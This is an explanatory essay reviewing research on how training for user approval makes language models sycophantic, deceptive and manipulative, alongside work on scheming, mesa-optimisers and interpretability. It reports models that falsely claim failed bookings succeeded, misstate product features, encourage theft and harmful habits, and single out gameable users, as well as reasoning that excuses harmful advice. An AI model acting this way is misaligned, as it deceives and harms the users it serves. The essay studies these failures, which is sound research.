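More than 80% of the trained model's answers got the top satisfaction rating, far more than before training. This behavior overlaps with sycophancy, since customers presumably hope that the cheapest product has what they want. But a customer who asks whether a phone has 5G hasn't claimed that it does, so an assistant that wrongly says yes is creating a mistaken belief rather than agreeing with one, much like a booking assistant that hides a failed booking.

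The model might have become confused about the products, or it might have had the right information and not reported it. To distinguish these, Liang and colleagues asked the model a separate multiple-choice question about each feature and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief, $p$. They compared this with its claim to the customer, $y$, which is 1 if it said the product had the feature and 0 if it said it didn't. Their *Bullshit Index*, named after Frankfurt's idea of speech that is indifferent to truth, is

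$$\text{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. The index is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because it would be lying and not indifferent. After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. This depends on treating the multiple-choice probabilities as beliefs, which is debatable. The trained model still wasn't completely indifferent to the truth, since it denied that the product had the feature in 26% of cases where the product lacked it, compared with 6% of cases where the description didn't mention it.

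These figures could come from a habit of saying yes. Saying yes would have earned high ratings from most customers in training, since people who rate an assistant before the phone arrives can't penalise it for a missing feature. The model therefore doesn't need to predict that a particular customer will be pleased.

Liang and colleagues also counted vaguer faults, such as true statements that mislead. An investment assistant might say that a fund has had strong returns and leave out its high risks. In the shopping tests, such statements became 57.8 percentage points more common after RLHF. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, the increase was only about 8 points. The model that labelled the statements agreed with the majority of human judges in 70 to 90% of cases. But the human judges agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, so these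 counts are less reliable than the counts of plain claims about a product's features.

### Messages chosen to win over an audience

Developers and companies can also select answers for sales, votes or clicks. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this on two open eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Twenty simulated people with different life stories, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two versions of each message. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the winning versions. They had instructed the models to stay truthful, but the simulated audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't compare them with the source texts.

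The table shows how the trained models did against their untrained versions and how often another model, GPT-4o, found false or misleading claims in their messages.

| Task and model | Contests won by the trained model | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
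| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, but several of the changes are tiny. The number of misleading sales pitches from Qwen rose from about 9 to about 15 out of 1,024, and training hardly made its pitches more popular. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and less misleading.

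El and Zou tried a second training method, in which the model learned both to copy the winners and to predict the audience's comments. In one example, a model trained this way advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. On average, though, this method increased harmful content about as much as the simpler one did, so learning to predict the comments wasn't necessary for the effect.

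The choice of audience mattered more. When El and Zou replaced the audience's life stories with facts such as age, education and income, sales pitches still became more misleading on average, but campaign messages didn't. With the simpler training method, both models made fewer false claims in social media posts, which is consistent with the covariance result.

El and Zou checked the sales result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The trained model's style therefore appeals to people and not only to GPT-4o-mini, but fewer than 3% of the pitches contained false claims, so the result doesn't show that people liked those claims. El and Zou add that real customers may know enough to punish false claims that a simulated audience would miss.

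*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied real people on a much larger scale. Nearly 77,000 British adults reported their opinions before and after discussing political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers had told the models to be persuasive, so the study doesn't test whether approval training produces persuasion by accident, but it does show how accuracy changes when a developer selects for persuasion.

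One of their methods was best-of-N sampling, which generated at least 12 candidate replies at every turn and chose the one that a reward model predicted would change the person's mind the most. The reward model was trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations. With open Llama models, this method moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. It made a Llama model with eight billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

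Fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made the models' claims 4.9 points more accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

The larger drops in accuracy came from other changes. GPT-4o's March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower, although the two are thought to be the same size. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed between the two versions, so nobody outside the company can say whether users' approval contributed to these differences.

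People seem to have been persuaded by the number of factual claims a model made, not by the false ones in particular. The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, true or false, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. They also found no sign that false claims persuaded people more than true ones after accounting for the total number of claims. However, a model that makes more claims tends to get more of them wrong.

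This makes the errors look like a by-product, as when a neatly laid-out answer happens to be wrong. But the participants also couldn't easily check dozens of claims during a nine-minute chat. If they had caught the false ones, those might have counted against the model, and selection for persuasion could have favoured fewer, more accurate claims.

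## Answers that change the user or the later feedback

An answer can also win approval by *steering*, which means changing the user's beliefs, choices or later feedback. Flattery matches the views the user already has, and convincing mistakes also win approval from users as they are. Suppose the woman with the café plan can't decide whether to sign the lease or try a market stall first. Suppose also that new leaseholders are excited for a few weeks, and that excited people rate their assistant generously. An assistant that pushes its users towards signing would then get better ratings during those weeks.

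Training reinforces steering only if the later effect of an answer changes the reward for that answer. If the woman rates the advice before she has acted on it, and training never links her ratings in the following weeks to that advice, pushing her towards the lease brings no extra reward. Standard RLHF mostly lacks this link because it scores each answer on its own. But some effects are fast enough to influence the rating, as when an answer changes her mind while she reads it.

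### A predictor that makes its own task easier

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built what may be the simplest system that can influence its own later targets. It consists of two learned numbers, its predictions of two random targets. It takes no input and has no model of anything, so it can't plan. Both targets average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. But whenever the second prediction is above 0.5, the first target is exactly zero on the next step instead of random.

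Suppose the noise in each target has a variance of 1, the first prediction is zero and the second is $c$. The expected squared error on one step, added up over both targets, is

$$\text{cost}=v+1+c^2$$

where $v$ is 0 if the previous second prediction was above 0.5, and 1 if it wasn't. Honest predictions ($c=0$) cost 2 on every step. Raising $c$ to just above 0.5 costs 2.25 on the first step and about 1.25 on every step after that. The predictor accepts a small error on one target, and in return the other target becomes trivial to predict.

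Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this trick. It adjusts each number to reduce the error on the current targets, which moves the second number towards zero on average. The trick reduces the error of the first number one step later, and the gradient for the second number doesn't include that later reduction.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many copies of the predictor learn in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. The loop regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, including their learned numbers, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Because the targets are noisy, a copy's second number will sometimes drift above 0.5. If it stays there, that copy will beat one whose number hasn't drifted this way about two times in three when the loop compares their errors on a single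 step, which is a large advantage over many rounds.

The predictors almost never steered without the outer loop but often did with it, particularly in large populations and when copying was frequent. Both cases used the same measure of success.

Krueger and colleagues describe such results in terms that separate whether a behaviour would help from whether a system learns it. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *absent* if it wouldn't. It is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* from a learner that wouldn't. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. In the test with two numbers, the incentive to steer is present throughout, but it is hidden under gradient descent and revealed by the outer loop.

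A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains the agent half a point now but loses it a full point on the next step. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect. Adding an outer loop again made agents give up current reward for future reward.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, sometimes did this without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. An agent that is cooperating now has usually just cooperated, so its estimate of the value of cooperation includes rewards that came from its previous move. The result is fragile, because the agent always learned to defect without the favourable start that Krueger and colleagues gave it. But it shows that a long horizon isn't necessary,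 since a correlation between past and present behaviour can have the same effect.

They also proposed a remedy, *context swapping*, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step. A predictor that incurs the extra 0.25 then leaves the easier target to the next predictor. In both small tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level without an outer loop, except in small populations with very frequent copying, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

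Swapping failed in a more lifelike test, a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article always increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. The outer loop selected recommenders for predicting clicks accurately. It made them accurate sooner, but it also made the readership and its interests change faster. Above an accuracy of about 60%, recommenders trained with the outer loop had changed their readers more than equally accurate ones trained without it. Swapping made no significant difference to this effect. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit an environment whose copies become different over time, because a recommender that has adapted to one audience then has to serve another. A real news service would have the same difficulty, and it might not find interchangeable audiences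 to swap between.

The researchers designed the simulated readers to change with any recommender. The experiment is therefore evidence about how the training method affects the size of the change, but it provides little evidence about how easily real readers change.

### The Predict-O-Matic dispute

A similar question came up in discussions of much more powerful predictors. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, published in October 2019, is about a machine that learns to predict anything people ask about. As in Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy test, a prediction can change the outcome. If predictions that help bring themselves about turn out right more often, training might favour them, even though nobody asked the machine to influence events. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* lists the story with several later posts on the subject.

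Sceptics replied that gradient descent reduces the error on outcomes that have already happened and treats them as fixed, without calculating what a different prediction would have caused. If a developer trains the machine on an archive and then freezes it, its predictions can't affect the data it learns from.

The other side meant a different kind of training, in which the machine makes predictions in the real world, waits for the outcomes and learns from them. They conceded that gradient descent is a complicated case because it assumes the data stay constant. But they argued that a cruder method, which makes random changes and keeps whatever reduces the error, would produce a machine that looks for self-fulfilling predictions.

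One example from the debate shows that ordinary learning can also drift towards such predictions, though nothing selects for them. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, A and B. If the machine predicts B, then B always happens. If it predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time and B happens 1% of the time. The machine wrongly assumes that its predictions have no effect. It estimates how often B happens and predicts B with that frequency. If its estimate is $q$, then B actually happens with probability

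$$q+0.01\,(1-q)$$

This is always slightly more than $q$, so the estimate creeps upwards until the machine predicts nothing but B.

How quickly this happens depends on how the machine learns. If it gives equal weight to every round in its history, halving the remaining probability of A takes about $2^{100}$ times as many rounds as it has already seen, so in practice it never happens. If it moves its estimate 1% of the way towards each new outcome, the same change takes about 7,000 rounds on average. A correct proof about what happens in the limit may therefore have great practical importance or none.

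The two sides were partly talking about different things. Ordinary training can drift into a prediction that comes true once people hear it. Such a prediction is called a fixed point, and a later LessWrong post is titled *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023). A stop-gradient is a calculation that ignores the prediction's effect on the outcome. Drifting into a fixed point is different from searching for whichever prediction makes the world easiest to predict. In Krueger and colleagues' test, the steering predictors kept predicting a number that was wrong on average, because it made the other target easier to predict. To find a prediction like that, a training process has to give the predictor credit for the effects of its predictions, for example by comparing whole models after those effects have appeared.

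Companies compare whole models. OpenAI launched its April 2025 update of GPT-4o largely because users in a small trial liked it, and a trial that runs for long enough will also measure how the model has changed its users. Reinforcement learning can connect earlier answers to later feedback without comparing whole models, if the reward covers a whole conversation. It makes the answers that came before a high rating more likely, whether they matched what the user wanted or changed what the user wanted.

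### Training on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried this with a language model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model its developer had already trained to be safe, and had it talk to simulated users. In most experiments, another copy of the same model played the user and rated the answers from 1 to 10. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

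The conversations took place in four settings, with about 128,000 different starting situations.

| Setting | Replies by the model | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as drinking or theft | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | 2 | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see this | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
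| Action advice | 2 | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | To play down the risks so that the user tries it |
| Political questions | 1 | Asks a question that gives away their politics | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The original model behaved well in almost every setting, though it gave some bad advice and often agreed with users about politics. The harmful answers appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering taking medicines from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and gave tips on avoiding notice. Training also made Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters significantly more harmful, so the result isn't limited to one small model.

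Therapy talk and political questions mostly test flattery, since the users already have the desire or the opinion and rate the answer immediately. Action advice is the clearest case of steering. The users are undecided, and the first answer affects how likely they are to act. Those who act have a good experience in the simulation and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Training used the ratings from both turns, so it rewarded the first answer for the good mood it had led to.

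In booking assistance, the model learned both to deceive users and to change what they want. A false claim of success works like the convincing wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' study, because the user can't check it. The model also learned to ask users whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather, which changes what they want so that the failed booking no longer matters to them.

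Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming". They avoided the older term "feedback tampering" because it suggests deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in a person's values. In their settings, they found it more natural to say that the model exploited the way users already gave feedback. The experiment is therefore evidence that training can produce a model that steers users' choices within a conversation. Their longest conversations, with up to ten steps, didn't show whether training can also produce a model that gradually changes what people value. Training on those conversations was unstable, and the harm was not significantly greater than with one or two steps.

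### Targeting 2% of users

Few real people would approve of a therapist who recommended theft, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy conversations into two groups. One group gave *gameable feedback*, meaning harmful or misleading answers could raise their ratings. The other rated good advice more highly. A short profile before each conversation described the user's character, for example as gullible and dependent on the chatbot, or as independent.

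Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell.

Some invented ratings show why the small share offers so little protection. Suppose that gameable users give encouragement 9 points and good advice 5, while the others give encouragement 2 and good advice 8. If 2% of users are gameable, the average rating depends as follows on what the model does:

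| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Gives everyone good advice | 7.94 |
| Encourages only the gameable users | 8.02 |

Encouraging everyone would earn a very low average reward, so training moves away from it. Encouraging only gameable users earns the highest reward of any policy, though it raises the average by only 1%, which a developer would hardly notice. Training can reach this policy without planning because the formula for reweighting answers by their reward applies to each prompt separately, and the user's profile is part of the prompt. Answers that gameable users like therefore become more common after profiles like theirs, and the ratings of the other 98% of users mostly affect other prompts.

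The word "gullible" might have given the model a hint. To check, the researchers removed all such descriptions from the profiles, so that gameable users differed from the others only in their favourite colour. Gameable users might have a lucky red armband, for instance, and the others a blue stress ball. The model learned to treat the two groups differently even faster than before. Liking red doesn't make a person easier to influence, so the model can't have used general knowledge of people to work out who was vulnerable. It only had to learn which details went with which ratings. Williams and colleagues think the word "gullible" may have slowed training by making the original model more careful.

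In another experiment, the starting situations were identical for both groups, so the model could tell users apart only by talking to them. It then made many mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. With the invented ratings above, encouragement earns a higher average rating whenever the chance that the user is gameable is over 60%, so a model that can't tell which users are gameable will sometimes encourage some who aren't. If gameable users are rare and look like everybody else, encouragement should rarely earn a higher average rating.

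Paid raters are harder to target than users because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in the conversation, and some assistants also have access to earlier conversations.

### Countermeasures that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user feedback without the harm. The simpler one was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy talk, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data.

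The other method used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions, including one with a written list of principles and one that trained the model against the conversations the judge rejected. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

In booking assistance, the judge had access to the failed tool calls, and its instructions described hiding errors from the user as deceptive. This stopped the model from learning to claim false successes, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the judge was worse at detecting. This would be expected if ratings still favour any answer that avoids the bad news, because removing the most obvious of those answers from the training data leaves the subtler ones as the highest-rated answers left.

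The judge did better on therapy talk and political questions, where most of what it let through was harmless or borderline. But the model still became harmful after training on these milder examples, apparently by generalising from them. A filter can therefore catch every clearly bad example and still let through enough for the model to learn the behaviour.

Standard tests didn't reliably catch the problem either. The researchers ran a common test for toxic language and two of the sycophancy tests from the 2023 study of five assistants. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users had been gameable, there was no difference, presumably because the test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. The models with added safety training scored better on the tests but were still harmful in therapy conversations, so a developer who relied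 on the scores would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

### How realistic the simulated users are

No real people took part in the experiment, and parts of it are artificial. The booking tool always fails. In the action advice scenario, users who try something harmful enjoy it and never suffer the bad consequences. The researchers instructed the model that played the gameable users to like bad advice. They acknowledge that the simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting.

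The researchers reply that if training produces a model that targets even 2% of users, a small minority of real people need only give this kind of feedback sometimes, which seems likely. People enjoy having their opinions confirmed, they give ratings before the consequences appear, and they can't see everything an assistant does. Wen and colleagues' experiment with real raters, which the researchers also cite, offers some support, but those raters judged reading and programming tasks, not personal advice.

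The 2% result also depends on the quality of the feedback. Each simulated user produced a fairly precise score for every conversation. Real users rarely give feedback, and they give it for many reasons, so a signal from 2% of them would be much harder to detect, though a company with hundreds of millions of users has far more feedback to learn from. The experiment shows that a simple method can find and exploit gameable users when the feedback reveals them, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in deployed products.

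Williams and colleagues also gave some models a hidden scratchpad to reason in. The scratchpad text matters mainly for deciding whether such a model has a strategy.

### How real users rated conversations that could mislead them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied real users' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and Sharma had led the 2023 tests of sycophancy. Their automated system examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 without showing them to the researchers. It looked for three risks: that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, that the user was handing moral judgements over to Claude, and that the user was handing over personal decisions or actions. The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a single transcript rarely shows whether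 the user came to harm.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, though that would still be about 76,000 a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

Claude most often encouraged false beliefs by agreeing with something the user already believed, and it rarely invented them outright. In the worst cases, users described ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof that someone was persecuting them, and Claude emphatically confirmed it. The users then came back with larger claims. Most of the conversations that risked creating false beliefs escalated like this. Each answer only matched what the user had just said, but the user's beliefs could end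 up far from where they started, which makes flattery hard to distinguish from steering in such a conversation.

The study also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with each of the three kinds of risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. The same pattern appeared across different subjects.

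The ratings were different when there were signs that harm had already happened. Some users said they had sent a message Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". Conversations in which users had acted or judged against their own values got clearly fewer thumbs-up than average, but those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs got more. Someone who regrets a text message knows that something went wrong, while someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may feel that Claude helped them see the truth. Training on these ratings would therefore discourage harm that users notice before they rate and encourage harm that they don't.

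This comparison can't show that the risky answers caused the high ratings. Users who treat Claude as a mentor may rate everything generously, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, not a single answer. The classification is rough too. Over 95% of the labels a Claude model assigned were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, from "none" to "severe".

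The study also doesn't show that training on approval produced these conversations. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released two new models. But the rise was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues can't separate the effect of the models from changes in who used Claude, who left ratings, and how much people were willing to confide.

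The researchers did test a reward model directly. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had been trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 prompts that invited risky answers, and kept the 360 most likely to draw them out. They then generated 32 answers to each prompt and used best-of-N sampling to select those the reward model scored higher. This barely changed the share of risky answers. The reward model's scores therefore didn't favor risky answers the way users' ratings appeared to, but they didn't filter them out either. Because the prompts were artificial and selected to produce risky answers, the result is weak evidence about the average conversation. It does suggest that the pressure towards risky answers depends on how much weight a developer gives to users' ratings.

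## How to tell a selected habit from a strategy

Selection on approval can produce manipulative answers without any strategy in the model, but a particular model may still have one. A defender of the threshold argument could reply that the models in these experiments had already begun to plan, and that the count of flattering or false answers would be much the same whether or not they had.

The reply has some force, because training that selects habits might also select strategies. Suppose the manager of the car dealership stops editing the card and keeps whichever recruits sell the most cars. Some of them just have good cards, while others have learned to spot a nervous customer and choose a story to suit. Because this skill sells more cars, the manager ends up with skilled salesmen without having asked for any. Training that rewards pleasing answers likewise rewards whatever helps a model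 find them, which could include an accurate picture of its raters. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, expect models to exploit flaws in their reward once they understand enough about their own situation.

### Four ways to arrive at the same compliment

A woman asks an assistant whether to put her savings into a café, and it tells her that people with her instincts rarely regret taking the leap. At least four mechanisms could produce that answer.

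The simplest explanation is a *fixed habit*: the model compliments everyone who describes a plan, because compliments were rated well in training. With a *triggered habit*, the model gives the compliment only when the message contains a cue, such as the word "dream", that went with good ratings for compliments in training. The model can respond to the cue without representing why it matters. For example, a model trained by Williams and colleagues used users' favourite colours as a cue.

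A model that uses *prediction* estimates what this particular reader will believe after reading, and the estimate shapes its answer. A model that uses *planning* compares the predicted effects of several possible answers, perhaps several turns ahead, and gives the one whose effects it predicts will win the most approval.

A model needs strategic capability to plan, but not to act from habit. Prediction is a borderline case, since the model represents the reader's beliefs but may never compare answers by their effect on her. The same model can also use different mechanisms for different tasks.

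### What would change, and for which mechanism

All four mechanisms produce the same compliment in an ordinary chat, so a test has to change something.

One could change what the raters favor. Suppose raters have always liked compliments, the developer now tells them to mark compliments down, and the model reads about this in a document before it receives any new ratings. One could also change who does the rating. Suppose a bank's loan officer starts to judge the answers, and nobody like her took part in the training. A third option is to give the model a reason to wait. Suppose frank criticism in its first reply would annoy the woman and lower that reply's rating, but would make her believe the praise in its third reply and so raise the total rating.

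| Mechanism | The model reads that raters now dislike compliments | A loan officer rates the answers | Criticism now would make later praise more convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | Keeps paying compliments | Compliments her too | Compliments now |
| Triggered habit | Keeps responding to the same cues | Compliments her if her messages contain the cues | Compliments now |
| Prediction | Stops | Writes what a loan officer would find convincing | Compliments now |
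| Planning | Stops, or disguises the compliment | Does the same, and may first ask what she is looking for | May criticise first |

The last column applies only if training never rewarded the whole sequence of criticism followed by praise. If it did, a habit could also produce the sequence. The two-number predictor too made a sacrifice for a later gain, even though it couldn't plan, so a sacrifice is evidence of planning only if the opportunity is new to the model.

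Real models are also unlikely to fit the other predictions cleanly. A model with thousands of triggered habits may treat a loan officer sensibly because she resembles an accountant in its training data. A model that plans might realise that somebody is testing it and behave as if it had a harmless habit. So an answer that changes as it would if the model were predicting or planning is more informative than an answer that stays the same.

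Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its own previous move, tests whether a system will give something up for a later gain. An agent that never tries to influence its environment in this way is *consequence-blind*. Researchers have discussed giving the test to language models, but it doesn't transfer easily. Its designers built it to compare learning algorithms, which discover the payoffs by playing. Someone would have to explain the payoffs to a language model that has already been trained, and it isn't obvious how to give a goal to a model that has only learned to continue text. If the model cooperated, it might just be imitating the many people in its training text who cooperate. Writing the game in an invented language might help, if the language were so unfamiliar that the model couldn't rely on imitation.

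### Models that training can't tell apart

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a model that predicts people's beliefs without planning. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera would show after various sequences of actions, and carries out a sequence whose footage people would approve of. Some sequences could end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a tampered camera, and the footage would still look perfect.

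To catch this, the developers train a second part of the system, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on simple cases, where people are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these cases. The *direct translator* puts the system's information about the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* answers with its prediction of what a person watching the footage would conclude. The two agree on every simple case but disagree when the footage is misleading. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces their mistakes.

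The human simulator could mislead people without planning anything, but it needs a detailed model of how they think. A simpler habit, such as answering yes whenever the footage looks normal, could reproduce many of the same mistakes without one. So a model that copies its raters' errors isn't necessarily simulating the raters. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training would produce a human simulator. They consider the possibility because they want a training method that works even in the worst case, and they can't rule a simulator out.

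*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a more exact counterpart to *planning*. It defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is always a search, and it usually produces a model that, like the bottle cap, does no searching of its own. But it could also produce a model that does, which the paper calls a *mesa-optimiser*. The paper compares this to evolution, which gave plants only ready-made responses but gave humans brains that pursue goals, including goals that evolution never selected for, such as not having children.

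On this definition, whether a model is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. Behaviour can still show what the model follows. In one example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. Testing it in a maze with blue doors and red objects shows whether it learned to go to doors or to red things. But a simple reflex to move towards red would give the same result as a plan to reach red things, so the test doesn't show whether the agent searches. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether a system needs internal search to pursue a coherent objective.

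Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report about the diamond, distinguished between two kinds of misaligned model in a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes. She imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are saints, who want to help. *Sycophants* will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. *Schemers* have their own plans and will please the child only until they have the job.

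A model doesn't need to be nearly as strategic as Cotra's sycophants to show the sycophancy that researchers have measured in assistants. Her sycophants pursue approval as a goal. One of her examples is a journalism model that fabricates video interviews because exciting stories attract readers. If people catch it and mark it down, it may learn to cover its tracks. A schemer would do the same until it no longer needed anyone's approval. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* equates schemers with *deceptive alignment*, Hubinger and colleagues' term for when a model learns what training rewards and does it only as a means to something else.

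The hiring analogy doesn't fit a model with a selected habit, because everyone who applies for a job has a motive. Cotra acknowledges this and reports that optimists find the analogy too anthropomorphic and often expect models to act "largely out of habit". Pessimists, she reports, think training will favour long-term goals because such goals are a simple way to do well at many complicated tasks.

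### What a model writes when users can't see it

Williams and colleagues trained one of their models on therapy conversations in which 10% of users were gameable. They then gave it a hidden scratchpad, where it could reason before replying, and showed it pairs of conversations that differed only in the character traits that marked the user as gameable or not.

The model's scratchpad, where a plan to exploit people would be expected to appear, mostly contained excuses. Its reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, even when the researchers had written the situation to make that as hard as possible. Sometimes the model misread the situation to reach that conclusion. Writing out its reasoning almost never led it to identify the advice as harmful. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human tendency to justify what one already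 wants to do.

The model showed some signs of strategy. It was quite often willing to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their own good, and in rare cases it gave openly harmful motives without mentioning the user's welfare.

The excuses fit a habit in which the model settles on the advice first and justifies it afterward. Training hadn't used the scratchpad, so no rating had rewarded the excuses directly. The researchers speculate that the model had learned to justify bad advice to users and then carried those justifications into its private reasoning. But what a model writes in a scratchpad may not reflect how it reaches its answer. It could have a plan even when it writes an excuse, and a plan it does write down may not have produced the advice. The analysis is also qualitative and gives no count of how often each kind of reasoning appeared.

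### Looking inside models that agree with their users

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity, so they do not have to trust what it writes. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They used science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user said something like "I believe the answer is (B)".

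A language model processes text in a series of layers. The researchers ran each question with and without the user's opinion, copied the internal activity at one layer from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how much this restored the right answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying began to help at around layer 12, although the model didn't settle on an answer until after layer 16. In a control with no user opinion, they changed the correct letter by relabelling the options, and copying had almost no effect before layer 17. The early effect must therefore come from the opinion, which enters before the model retrieves an answer and biases what it retrieves.

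Chen and colleagues traced the opinion to a small set of *attention heads*, components that move information from one part of the text to another. Disabling a few of them removed most of the agreement and only slightly reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the researchers used open-ended trivia questions. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

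When the user asked only "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer. So deference and capitulation seem to work differently inside these models, which fits Yao and colleagues' finding that the two mostly arise at different stages of training.

This looks a lot like a triggered habit. The user's opinion shifts the answer, and the experiment found no step where the model predicts her reaction. But the experiment wasn't designed to find one. A model that predicted her reaction would also have to take in her opinion first, so disabling the heads that carry the opinion would stop the prediction too. The researchers also supplied the opening words of each reply, up to the letter of the answer, which left the model little room to plan.

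Other interpretability work has the same limitation, because both a habit and a plan could leave a pattern that a classifier can detect. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier can pick out sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B's activity, and that shifting the activity makes the model less sycophantic. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) looks for similar patterns when models drop a correct answer after a user objects. Such methods could still help developers reduce sycophancy.

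### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct test is to change the raters' preferences and let the model learn of the change only by reading about it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* with a *grader*, an automated process that scores a model's work. They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. None of the documents showed a model acting on this information, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

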